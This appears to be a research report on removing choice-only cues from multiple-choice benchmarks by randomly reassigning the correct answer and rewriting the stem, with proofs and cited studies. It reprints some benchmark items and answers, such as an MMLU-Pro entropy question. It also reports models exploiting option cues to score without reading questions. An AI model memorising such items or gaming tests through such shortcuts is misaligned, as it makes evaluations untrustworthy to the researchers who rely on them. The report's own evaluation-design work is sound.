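# Randomly reassigning the correct answer to remove choice-only cues from multiple-choice benchmarks

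## How a model can answer a multiple-choice question without reading it

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure what a language model knows or can work out. Each item has a stem (the text of the question) and a list of options. One option is the key, the answer scored as correct, which many papers call the gold answer. The others are distractors. The format has stayed common largely because a program can grade answers simply by comparing the model's choice with the key.

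Teachers have long known that keys and distractors tend to look different, and that a test-taker who notices the difference can often pick the key without understanding the stem, or even seeing it. One possible repair is a procedure this report calls "answer reassignment", since it has no settled name in the literature. It keeps the options, picks one at random to be correct, and rewrites the stem so that this option is the right answer. Someone who sees only the options should then do no better than chance. The need for this repair depends on how much the options reveal about the key, which researchers measure with a simple test.

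### The choice-only test

A model's choice-only accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly when given the options but not the stem, the text of the question. Uniform random guessing among k options is right 1/k of the time, so chance is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. If items differ in their number of options, chance for the whole benchmark is the average of 1/k over the items. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical image questions, computes chance this way. If choice-only accuracy is above chance by more than luck would explain, either the model remembers the items from its training data or the options contain a choice-only cue, which is any feature of the options that points to the correct answer.

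Researchers run the test in two ways, and the results mean somewhat different things. They can prompt an ordinary language model to choose an answer from the options alone, or they can train a classifier on many option lists labeled with the correct answers and then score it on new lists.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) prompted four open models with only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (pick the most likely continuation of a short passage). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 worked examples, depending on the benchmark, that showed the options and the correct answer but not the question or passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models significantly beat a majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent answer in the dataset. The largest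 margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the model chose the right ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage.

Could the models simply have memorised the items? To check, the same researchers ran prompts that only memory could answer, for example a stem followed by four identical copies of the key. Accuracy on these prompts edged past the baseline only once, so exact recall probably explains little. (A model that had trained on the items with the options in a different order could slip through this check, as they acknowledge.)

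Newer models score higher. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them without worked examples on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised choice-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on long deliberation. The prompt also affected scores. Replacing the instruction to use "any strategy necessary" with a standard one lowered the smallest Gemini model's accuracy on ARC from 48.4% to 41.3%. The models whose scores fell did worse mainly because they declined to answer more often. Prompted scores are therefore best read as minimums, since a better prompt might raise them.

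None of this shows that a model relies on the cues when it can also see the question, though *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that reasoning models are especially good at using the options.

### What a trained classifier finds

Training a classifier lets it learn patterns specific to one benchmark, while a prompted model can use only patterns it has already learned. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they split the test set in half at random, trained the classifier on one half and scored it on the other.

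| Benchmark | Options per item | Chance | Choice-only accuracy after training | Share solved beyond lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The accuracies come from Chandak and colleagues, and the last column is a rough correction for guessing added here. Suppose the classifier identifies the correct answer in a share $s$ of the items and guesses among the $k$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $s + (1-s)/k$, and solving for $s$ gives the column. Chandak and colleagues treat the raw accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question. That bound is a bit high, because random guessing alone would get a quarter of MMLU right.

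MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, which should have cut the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 10%. The classifier's accuracy still rose, from 39% on MMLU to 41% on MMLU-Pro. Its result on MMMU-Pro is more surprising because that benchmark's questions are about images, and the classifier scored 51% without seeing the image or the question.

Training strongly affects how well a model can answer from the options alone. The same Qwen3-4B, when only prompted with MMLU-Pro's options, got 23%, so an audit that only prompted the model would have missed more than half of the excess over chance. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show the same effect in a related test, where a text-only model gets the question and options of a visual benchmark but no picture. They trained the model on four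 fifths of the items, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every item had a score. Before training, the model scored nearly the same on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) and on MMStar (24.2). Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training a small model on the benchmark's text barely improved its score. GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge rather than from regularities in the benchmark.

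Even the trained scores are only lower bounds on how different keys and distractors are. To see why, put all possible keys in one pile and all possible distractors in another, and treat the piles as two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over texts. Someone flips a fair coin, draws an option from the corresponding pile, and asks a classifier which pile it came from. The best conceivable classifier is right with probability

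$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,TV(P,Q), \qquad TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is 0 when the piles are identical and 1 when they share no text at all. Any real classifier does at most this well. So if one is right 70% of the time in the long run, the distance must be at least 0.4. If another is right 50% of the time, nothing follows, because the piles may be identical or the classifier may have missed the difference. The argument carries over to k options side by side. There the ceiling is the probability of the likeliest key given the whole list, averaged over items.

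When Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, it scored close to Qwen3-4B on MMLU but stayed at the baseline on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. An auditor using only DeBERTa would have concluded that those two benchmarks had no choice-only cues. A high choice-only score is therefore good evidence of cues, but a score near chance is weak evidence that there are none. The strength of that evidence depends on how capable the classifier was and how much data it had.

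### Where the cues come from

Many cues probably arise because people write correct answers and distractors differently. A careful writer adds detail and qualifications to the correct answer until nobody can dispute it, then writes the distractors more quickly because they only have to be wrong.

Chandak and colleagues give an example from the biology part of MMLU-Pro. The question asks which components typical of eukaryotic cells (those of animals, plants and fungi) are missing from bacteria. Nine of the ten options name three components each, such as flagella, pili and plasmids. The correct option names six: nuclear membrane, histones, mitotic spindle apparatus, Golgi apparati, mitochondria and endoplasmic reticulum. A model can pick it out by its longer list, without knowing any biology.

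Option length can reveal the correct answer to many items. Safety researchers use the WMDP-Bio benchmark to check that a model lacks biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of its items, against 25% by chance, and options like "All of the above" are correct most of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three different models all chose the correct answer on the same 405 of 1,273 items (31.81%) without seeing the question. Items written by language models can have the same problem. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models wrote questions for one another, and for one question type, most models made the correct answer the longest option in over half of their items. Choosing the longest option couldn't fully explain how well models answered the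 questions, so they must have used other signals too.

A model may not need to learn from the benchmark to associate longer options with correctness. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined 200 image questions in which the correct option was short and the wrong option was long. A preference for the long wrong option appeared in the middle layers of a vision-language model, well before it produced an answer. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model had learned a general association between length and correctness.

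Wording can also hint at the key. Guides for exam writers have long warned against distractors that contain words like "always", "never" or "only", because few absolute claims are true and practised test-takers rule them out. By the same logic, a hedged option looks correct. Wang and colleagues tested several such cues by editing medical items to remove one cue without changing the key or the medical content. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when they evened out the option lengths (306 items), by 3.50 when they toned down conspicuous distractors (101 items), and by 4.77 when they edited items in which only the key had a certain kind of phrase, such as a location or a direction (another 101 items). The editing may also have made some distractors more plausible, so the removed cues may not account for the whole drop.

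Other cues appear only when the options are compared with each other. A test-taker can sometimes get an item right by picking the option that looks different from the rest. One MMLU-Pro item asks for a change in entropy. Nine of its ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct answer is 0 with no unit. In slides for the 2024 paper, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger use an algebra question with the options "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6", where the correct answer is the only option with two numbers.

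In the 2024 paper, Balepur and colleagues also tried to measure how much such comparisons contribute. They gave the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted the answers into a score comparable with ordinary accuracy: 0.25 if the model rejected all four options, 0 if it accepted some but rejected the correct one, and otherwise 1 divided by the number it accepted. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than choice-only accuracy with the full list, which suggests that the models were comparing options with each other. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher when they saw one option at a time, so the individual endings seem to have been enough for those two models.

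The case study that exploits the odd one out most thoroughly is by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, and Chandak and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. It uses the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Turner went through 256 of its items with two rules. The first removes any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. For example, it removes "Jesus turned water into wine" if "water can be turned into wine" is also an option. The second picks the option that stands apart from the rest. A small decision tree applies both rules and guesses from whichever set of remaining options is smaller. Based on hand labelling, the tree would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%. Alex Cloud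 later pointed out a logical error in the first rule, which may make the 79.6% slightly too high. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a two-option version, but a trained classifier can also beat it.

When different writers produce the key and the distractors, a classifier can use differences in style to pick the key and ignore the subject matter. In HellaSwag, people wrote the keys and a model wrote the distractors, and it had the highest choice-only accuracy of the three benchmarks in the 2024 paper. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra distractors that lengthened the lists from four options to ten. Implausible distractors make the key easier to pick. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in items, flagged such distractors in 17% of the sampled MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% in MMLU. Cues can remain even when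 all the options have the same writer. Chandak and colleagues also trained their classifier on a replica of MMLU for which a language model had written the stems, keys and distractors. The classifier reached 61% accuracy, apparently because the model had still written one option to be true and the others to be false.

A model can also find the key by guessing the question from the options, which is harder to call a flaw. *BenchMarker* has an item with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or might reason that the other three are hard to dispose of safely, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. In the 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues read the written reasoning of three models and compared the questions the models guessed with the real ones.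 On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the models found the key, compared with 9% when they missed it. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues later counted an item as having a shortcut only if models found the key while guessing the wrong question, and the share of TruthfulQA items with a shortcut dropped from 83% to 6%.

They conclude that choice-only accuracy overstates how many items have shallow flaws. That seems right in that a model that reconstructs the question is using some of the knowledge the item was meant to test. But if the score is meant to show that the model read and understood the stem, a stem that can be guessed from the choices is still a leak, and choice-only accuracy should reflect it.

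### Why shuffling the options leaves the cues in place

Benchmark users already shuffle the options as a standard precaution, but this addresses position and label bias rather than choice-only cues. A language model may favour option A, or the last option, whatever the text says, so its score rises with how often the correct answer appears in the favoured place.

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a set of 1,000 items that isolates these habits. The stems and options are strings of random words, and the correct option is chosen at random from four, so guessing would score about 25%. They then moved the correct answer to the same position in every test item and in the five worked examples that preceded it. In the usual format, where options are lettered and the model answers with a letter, some models scored above 95% and no model averaged below 40%, because they had picked up the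 pattern from the examples. When the researchers replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell close to 25%, although others stayed around 50%.

Shuffling each item's options independently breaks the link between position and correctness, so favoring a particular position no longer gives a model any advantage on average. The link between an option's text and its correctness remains. Rules such as "pick the longest option" or "pick the one without a unit" select the same text in every order, so they are exactly as accurate after the shuffle as before. The same is true of anything a classifier has learned about the style of correct answers.

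*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports a test of a small model, gemma-2b-it, on WMDP-Bio items with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model chose the correct answer in every order for 172 items. Given only the options, without the question, it still did so for 39 of those items. A preference for certain positions can't explain this, because the correct answer appears in each position in six of the 24 orders. If an item counts as correct when the model succeeds in at least 20 of the 24 orders, the figure rises from 39 to 72.

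## The procedure step by step, with a worked example

Unlike shuffling, answer reassignment can change which text is correct. No paper or post appears to have proposed the full procedure, although several papers use parts of it. For an item with k options, it works like this:

1. Copy the options exactly. Nobody may edit, add or remove one after this point.
2. Draw one option at random. This is the target, the option that will become the new key.
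3. Write a stem that makes the target correct and every other option wrong.
4. Give the new stem and the options to a solver (a person or a model) who didn't write the stem and doesn't know the target. The stem passes if the solver picks the target and finds no other option that also fits.
5. If the stem fails, write another one for the same target. Don't draw again.
6. Shuffle the options.
7. When the whole benchmark is finished, rerun the choice-only test.

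The draw takes no account of how the options look, so choice-only accuracy should fall to chance.

The ban on editing in step 1 matters most when a writer can't find a good stem for a clumsy target and is tempted to tidy the target's wording. Only the option picked by the draw would get this edit, so the tidier wording could give away the new key. Anyone who wants to fix typos or add missing units should do so before the draw.

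### Two versions of the draw

In a uniform draw, all k options are equally likely to become the target, including the original key. A forced swap draws only from the original distractors, so the original key is never the target.

The forced swap gives every item a new answer, so a model that memorised the old answers gets no credit for them. However, a reader who can use the old cues to spot the original key can rule it out, which reveals the answer when there are only two options. The uniform draw avoids this, but it leaves the original key correct in about a quarter of four-option items and a tenth of ten-option items.

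The item should get a new stem even when the uniform draw selects the original key. Otherwise, an unchanged stem would always mean that the original key was correct, and a model that could recognise an original stem, from memory or from its style, would be able to pick the right answer.

The choice of draw also affects how much the shuffle in step 6 matters. After a uniform draw, the new key is already equally likely to be in any position, even if the original author put most keys second. Shuffling still helps because a model may have memorised the original order. After a forced swap, shuffling is essential because a position that held most of the keys would now hold very few. The options in any worked examples in the prompt need shuffling too, since Nowak and colleagues found that models pick up a fixed answer position from them.

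### Failed stems and the final retest

Redrawing after a failure looks harmless, but it brings a cue back. Suppose a four-option item has three options for which a new stem passes 90% of the time, and one oddly worded option for which it passes only 30% of the time. If every failure leads to a new draw, the odd option becomes the key with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.9+0.9+0.9+0.3} = 0.1$$

and each of the others with probability 0.3. On items like this, a test-taker who avoids oddly worded options and guesses among the rest would score 30% without reading the stem.

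The solver can cause the same problem. A model that tends to pick long options will sometimes reject a good stem because the target is short. Redrawing the target after these rejections would gradually make long options correct more often than chance.

Dropping an item because no stem works for the drawn option, even after many attempts, has the same effect as redrawing, because an item survives only if the draw picked an option that was easy to write for. It's safer to decide which items are suitable before drawing. The strictest approach is to try to write a passing stem for each of the k options, keep the item only if all k stems pass, and then draw. This takes about k times as much writing.

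*BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, includes a ready-made prompt for the retest. The prompt shows a model only the options, allows any strategy, and asks for both an answer and a guess at the missing question. The guess is especially useful after reassignment because, if it matches the old question, the model has probably remembered or reconstructed the original item and will tend to choose the original answer. A thorough retest should also include a trained classifier.

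### The entropy item, worked through

The MMLU-Pro item about entropy, which Chandak and colleagues print in full, is a good test case. A 14 g sample of nitrogen at 298 K and 1.00 bar doubles its volume in an expansion that is isothermal (the temperature stays constant) and reversible (the process is gradual enough to run backwards). The task is to find the total change in entropy. Nine options are in J/K: −4.8, 2.3, −1.0, 1.5, 3.2, −2.3, 5.0, 4.1 and −3.5. The tenth option, 0 with no unit, is the correct answer.

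Fourteen grams of nitrogen is 0.5 mol. For a perfect gas at constant temperature, the gas's own entropy changes by

$$\Delta S_{\text{gas}} = nR\ln\frac{V_2}{V_1} = 0.5 \times 8.314 \times \ln 2 \approx 2.88 \text{ J/K}$$

where $n$ is the amount of gas in moles, $R$ is the gas constant, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the volumes before and after. In a reversible process, the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total change is 0.

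The correct answer therefore depends on the word "total". When Gemma3-27B, a Google model, answered the question without seeing the options, it calculated the change for the gas alone and gave 2.89 J/K, a small rounding error for 2.88. A test-taker who made the same mistake with the options in view would see that something was wrong, because neither value is among them.

Now suppose the draw picks 3.2 J/K. The total can't equal 3.2 in a reversible process, so the new stem has to ask about the gas alone. With $nR = 4.157$ J/K, the writer solves for the volume ratio $r = V_2/V_1$:

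$$4.157\,\ln r = 3.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = e^{3.2/4.157} \approx 2.16$$

The new stem could read, "A 14 g sample of nitrogen, treated as a perfect gas, expands reversibly at a constant 298 K to 2.16 times its initial volume. What is the change in entropy of the gas?" A solver who works this out gets 3.20 J/K. The nearest other options are 2.3 and 4.1, so rounding can't cause confusion. If the writer had left the word "total" in the stem, the solver would have answered 0, and the writer would have had to revise the stem to make the answer 3.2.

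The same formula works for the other options:

| Target | Change in the gas | Final volume ÷ initial volume |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 J/K | compression | 0.315 |
| −3.5 J/K | compression | 0.431 |
| −2.3 J/K | compression | 0.575 |
| −1.0 J/K | compression | 0.786 |
| 1.5 J/K | expansion | 1.43 |
| 2.3 J/K | expansion | 1.74 |
| 3.2 J/K | expansion | 2.16 |
| 4.1 J/K | expansion | 2.68 |
| 5.0 J/K | expansion | 3.33 |

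The logarithm of $r$ is negative only when $r$ is below 1, so if the stem asks about the gas, a negative target requires a compression. (Asking about the surroundings would reverse the signs.) If the randomly drawn target is 0, the writer can keep the question about the total and change the numbers, for example by tripling the volume.

The 0 still stands out because it has no unit. But under a uniform draw it's correct only one time in ten, so picking it for that reason is no better than guessing. It is also now a better distractor, because anyone who calculates the total out of habit will pick it.

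The new item doesn't test quite the same thing, though, because it requires a formula and a logarithm, while the original required only one idea and no arithmetic. A student who knows only that gases gain entropy when they expand can also narrow the ten options down to five. Reassignment can therefore make an item harder or easier even when every step goes well.

### Papers that already rewrite stems this way

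The closest early example used *COPA*, a set of commonsense items that each give a premise and ask which of two sentences is its more likely cause or effect. For *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), five fluent English speakers wrote new premises for 500 of these items so that the wrong option became the correct one. One original premise was that a stain came out of a shirt, and the correct cause was "I bleached the shirt". The new premise was that the shirt no longer had a hole, which made "I patched the shirt" correct.

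This is a forced swap, but the researchers also kept the original items. Each alternative is therefore correct once and wrong once, so the balance doesn't depend on chance. When they split the data to train models, they kept both versions of each item in the same subset. Otherwise a model could have learned the answer to one version and inferred that the other had the opposite answer. They also had crowdworkers solve samples of 100 items, with three workers per item. The majority answer was correct for 100% of the original sample and 97% of the balanced one, so the rewriting seems to have made few items unclear.

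For items with more options, the closest published instructions come from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They wanted to know whether a model would correctly answer a question it had rewritten. Their prompt tells the model to change the question but not the choices, so that one named option becomes the only correct one. In their example, the options are London, Paris, Madrid and Berlin, and "What is the capital of France?" becomes "What is the capital of England?" The prompt also asks the model to keep the topic and difficulty close to the original. The main difference from answer reassignment is that the new answer is always the option just before the original key, instead of being chosen at random.

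*DOPE* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a forced swap to detect exam answers copied from AI models. It hides altered questions in exam files where models will read them but students won't see them. Its prompt is used to generate a new stem for each distractor that makes that distractor correct, while keeping the options unchanged. This covers most of what the strict version of the procedure requires.

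But their prompt also allows stems unrelated to the original subject. One example replaces a question about the capital of France with "Where were the 2012 Olympics held?", which makes London correct. Another replaces a question about programming languages with one that asks which option has two plus signs, which makes C++ correct. That works as a trap, but in a benchmark it would test whether a model can spot the plus signs instead of what it knows about programming languages. For a benchmark, step 3 should require the new stem to test the same subject at a similar level.

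Some exams for people already reuse one set of options for several questions. *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education* describes one such question type.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend building contrast pairs, which are pairs of items with the same options but different stems and keys. They leave automatic methods to future work, noting that people often make these pairs by hand. An original item and its reassigned version form such a pair whenever the key changes. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) collected their pairs from existing datasets because human annotation is expensive and model-written data can be biased.

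### Which items take a new stem

Items whose options are names or numbers are usually the easiest, because a name or number can answer many different questions. *KNIGHT* (2026), a system for generating multiple-choice questions, uses "Which are prime numbers?" with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 as an example of a bad item, because more than one option is correct. (It counts two correct answers, 2 and 3, but 5 is also prime.) *KNIGHT* fixes the problem with a new stem and new options, but a new stem alone would be enough:

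- For 2, ask for the smallest prime.
- For 3, ask for the smallest odd prime.
- For 4, ask which number is not prime.
- For 5, ask for the smallest prime greater than 3.

The procedure can also work well when the options are lists. In the MMLU-Pro item about cell components, the key is a conspicuously long list of structures that bacteria lack. A writer could make "Flagella, pili, plasmids" correct, and the long list a distractor, by asking which list names the structures that let bacteria swim, attach to surfaces and carry extra genes. The original stem might not pass step 4, since another option lists the nuclear pore complex, peroxisomes and chloroplasts, which bacteria also lack.

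Another option, for items that come with a passage, is to change the passage and keep the question. *COFFEQA* (2026) creates training data this way, using a model to rewrite the passage as little as possible so that it supports a chosen answer. The new passage may contradict real facts, so this suits tests of reading better than tests of knowledge.

Items that ask which statement is true are much harder to reassign. Suppose the options are "Water expands when it freezes", "The Sun orbits the Earth", "Humans have three lungs" and "Gold floats on water". Only the first is true, regardless of the stem. Asking which statement is false would work with two options, but here it makes three options correct. The writer has to ask about something that sets one false statement apart, such as which one was part of Ptolemy's astronomy. That makes "The Sun orbits the Earth" correct, but the item now tests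 the history of science.

Negated stems have a similar problem. In the medical questions used by *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), about a fifth of the items ask which option is not true, or something similar. Deleting the "not" from a four-option item of this kind leaves three correct answers, so the writer needs a narrower question that only the target option answers correctly.

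Stems that ask for the best answer can also be a problem, because some distractors may be partly right. *WiCkeD* (2025) faced this problem with a different method, which replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above". If the best answer is removed but a weaker one remains, "None of the above" isn't clearly correct. In answer reassignment, the new stem has to make the target clearly better than every other option, including the old key.

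Some options refer to other options in the list. "None of the above" can be the target, since the writer only needs a question that none of the other options answers. "All of the above" and "Both A and B" can't meet the requirement in step 3, because they're correct only if other options are correct too.

These options complicate shuffling as well. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, found 18 questions with such options. It kept the original order when an option mentioned another by its letter. When an option said "all" or "none" of the above, it left that option at the end and shuffled the rest. For answer reassignment, it's simpler to remove items with "All of the above" or "Both A and B" before the draw.

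A checklist can help find difficult items in advance. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses one to decide which multiple-choice questions can become fill-in-the-blank questions. That checklist flags many of the same features, including negated stems, "which of the following" questions with no unique answer, and options that combine other options. But it's too strict for reassignment, because a reassigned item still shows its options.

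Chandak and colleagues similarly needed questions that models could answer without options. They asked a model to rate each MMLU-Pro question from 1 to 10 on this and kept those that scored at least 8, about 5,500 out of 12,000. Their filter favoured subjects with numerical answers, such as physics and engineering, and after human annotators filtered the questions further, far fewer were left in law, psychology and history. Answer reassignment could probably keep more questions, but it might shift the benchmark's mix of subjects in the same way.

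## Why choice-only accuracy should fall to chance, and when it does not

After a uniform draw, the options hold no information about which of them is correct, so no one who sees only the options can do better than random guessing. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) rely on the same idea for contrast pairs in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, where they write that a model that ignores the questions "can perform no better than random chance". They don't prove this, but a short proof shows what the result depends on.

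Several of those conditions are easy to break by accident. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named, and most of their inputs are illustrative numbers, not measurements.

### The proof

Let $O$ stand for everything a test-taker sees without the stem, meaning the $k$ options and their order. Let $T$ be the target. A uniform draw makes every option equally likely to be the target, whatever the options look like:

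$$P(T = i \mid O) = \frac{1}{k} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

The test-taker picks option $i$ with probability $g_i(O)$. These probabilities can depend on the options in any way, but they must add up to 1. The pick has no connection to the draw, so the chance of being right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid O) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(O) \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Someone who always picks the longest option will pick the target one time in $k$, and so will someone who can always recognise the original key.

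The result holds however capable the test-taker is. Even a classifier trained on other items from the reassigned benchmark gains nothing, because each item's correct answer was drawn independently. Every option now has the same chance of landing in the key pile described earlier, so the key and distractor piles have the same distribution and the distance between them is 0.

Balepur and colleagues found reasoning models that guess the missing question, and the proof also covers these models. A model that reconstructs the original question, or that memorised the original benchmark, will choose the original answer, which is correct in only $1/k$ of the reassigned items.

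If the reassigned items and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model can memorise the randomly chosen answers and score above chance without using any cue.

### A forced swap leaves a reverse cue

After a forced swap, the original key is never correct. Suppose a test-taker can spot the original key from the options in a share $p$ of items. If they keep picking the option that looks like the key, they are right only when they miss the original key and happen to land on the target:

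$$a = \frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

With four options and $p = 60\%$, that is 13.3%, far below chance. But a test-taker who knows about the swap can do the reverse, ruling out the suspicious option and guessing among the others. The target is among those others with probability $1-a$, so this scores

$$b = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

which is 28.9%. With perfect spotting it would be 33.3%. The effect depends heavily on the number of options:

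| Options | Chance | Following the cue, $p$ = 60% | Avoiding the cue, $p$ = 60% | Avoiding the cue, $p$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 13.3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.4% | 10.6% | 11.1% |

With two options, the cue is as useful as it ever was, just reversed. With ten, even perfect spotting gains only about one point.

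A classifier like the one Chandak and colleagues trained could learn the reversed rule from labelled examples. A model that is only prompted would probably keep following the old cue and score below chance, which an auditor might mistake for a successful repair. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a below-chance score of 16.8% on Ukrainian legal items after a different repair, and warns that an adversary could invert it. By the formula above, an adversary who ruled out the model's pick on those four-option items and guessed among the other three options would score 27.7%.

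Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reached a related conclusion about datasets with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews. If a word like "amazing" appears mostly in texts with one label, a model can use it as a shortcut to predict the label. They proved that, under strong assumptions, the only practical way for edits to remove such an association is to change the label about half the time.

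In BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions kept a detectable association with the answer. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the associations looked much the same after editing as before.

Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, and they acknowledge that human edits don't meet this assumption. Answer reassignment doesn't need it, because the options stay the same and a random draw decides whether the correct answer changes. With two options, a uniform draw changes the correct answer half the time on average, while a forced swap changes it every time.

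### Discarding failed stems brings the cue back

Even a uniform draw can go wrong if the team discards items whose new stems fail the check. The original author chose the options to go with a question that the original key answers, so a new stem for that key is probably easier to write than one for a distractor. Suppose stems for the original key pass 95% of the time and stems for each distractor pass 60% of the time. Among the four-option items that survive, the original key is correct in

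$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 3 \times 0.60} = 34.5\%$$

A test-taker who always picks the original key would score 34.5%. One who picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks a distractor at random would score 29.5%.

This example discards 31% of the items, which is realistic. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) discarded 32% of its newly written questions after checking them with crowdworkers. Models may also fail often at this kind of rewriting. Mancoridis and Hitzig had models rewrite questions to fit a chosen option and then answer their own rewritten questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about halfway between chance and perfect, though with a wide margin of error.

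Gardner and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain how human bias gets into datasets. In their model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source but rejects some of those in which a certain word appears with an unexpected label. If the probability of rejection is $r$, the share of the word's appearances that have the expected label rises from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The calculation for discarded stems gives the same formula when there are two options. With pass rates of 95% and 60%, $r$ is $1 - 0.60/0.95 = 0.37$, and the original key is correct in 61% of the surviving items. Gardner and colleagues point out that collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the new examples have the same bias.

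Allowing more attempts at each stem helps, as long as the target answer stays the same. If the writer gets three tries and each try has the same chance of passing, 99.99% of the original keys and 93.6% of the distractors end up with a working stem. The original key is then correct in 26.3% of surviving four-option items, close to the ideal 25%. However, some distractors may not fit any sensible question, no matter how many tries the writer gets.

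WinoGrande shows how later filtering can damage a balanced design. Its questions started out as pairs of nearly identical sentences, called twins, with the same two options but opposite answers. A well-known example of the format comes from an earlier test: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Each option is correct once in every pair, so preferring "trophy" regardless of the sentence does no better than chance.

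Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 38,000 pairs, but they checked each question separately. They then ran an algorithm that removed questions simple classifiers could answer from a numerical representation of the text. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that in many cases the algorithm removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the 12,282 questions in the filtered version have no twin. Researchers often use the development set because the test answers are not public, and *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that only 568 of its 1,267 questions still had their twin.

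The questions without a twin seem to be easier. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model trained on WinoGrande, scored 78.3% on the full development set and 71.5% on the questions with twins, which implies about 84% on those without. They suggest that the questions without twins may contain artifacts, accidental patterns that reveal the answer. But RoBERTa read the whole sentences, so the gap doesn't show that the options alone reveal the answer, and some of these questions may be easier for reasons other than artifacts.

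*WinoWhat* (2025), a later study of the same 1,267 questions, notes that the labels are balanced, so the first and second options are correct about equally often. Always choosing the same position therefore gives no advantage, but balanced labels don't restore the balance that the twins provided, in which each option's text was correct once and wrong once.

### Partial reassignment and edited options

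Some benchmarks contain items that are too hard to rewrite, and a team may decide to leave those alone. If it reassigns a fraction $f$ of the items with a uniform draw, and choice-only accuracy on the rest is $s$, the whole benchmark has a choice-only accuracy of

$$\frac{f}{k} + (1-f)s$$

Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier reached 41% accuracy on MMLU-Pro with ten options. Randomly reassigning the correct answer in half the items would lower that to 25.5%. Lowering accuracy to 12%, two points above chance, would require reassigning the answer in about 94% of the items.

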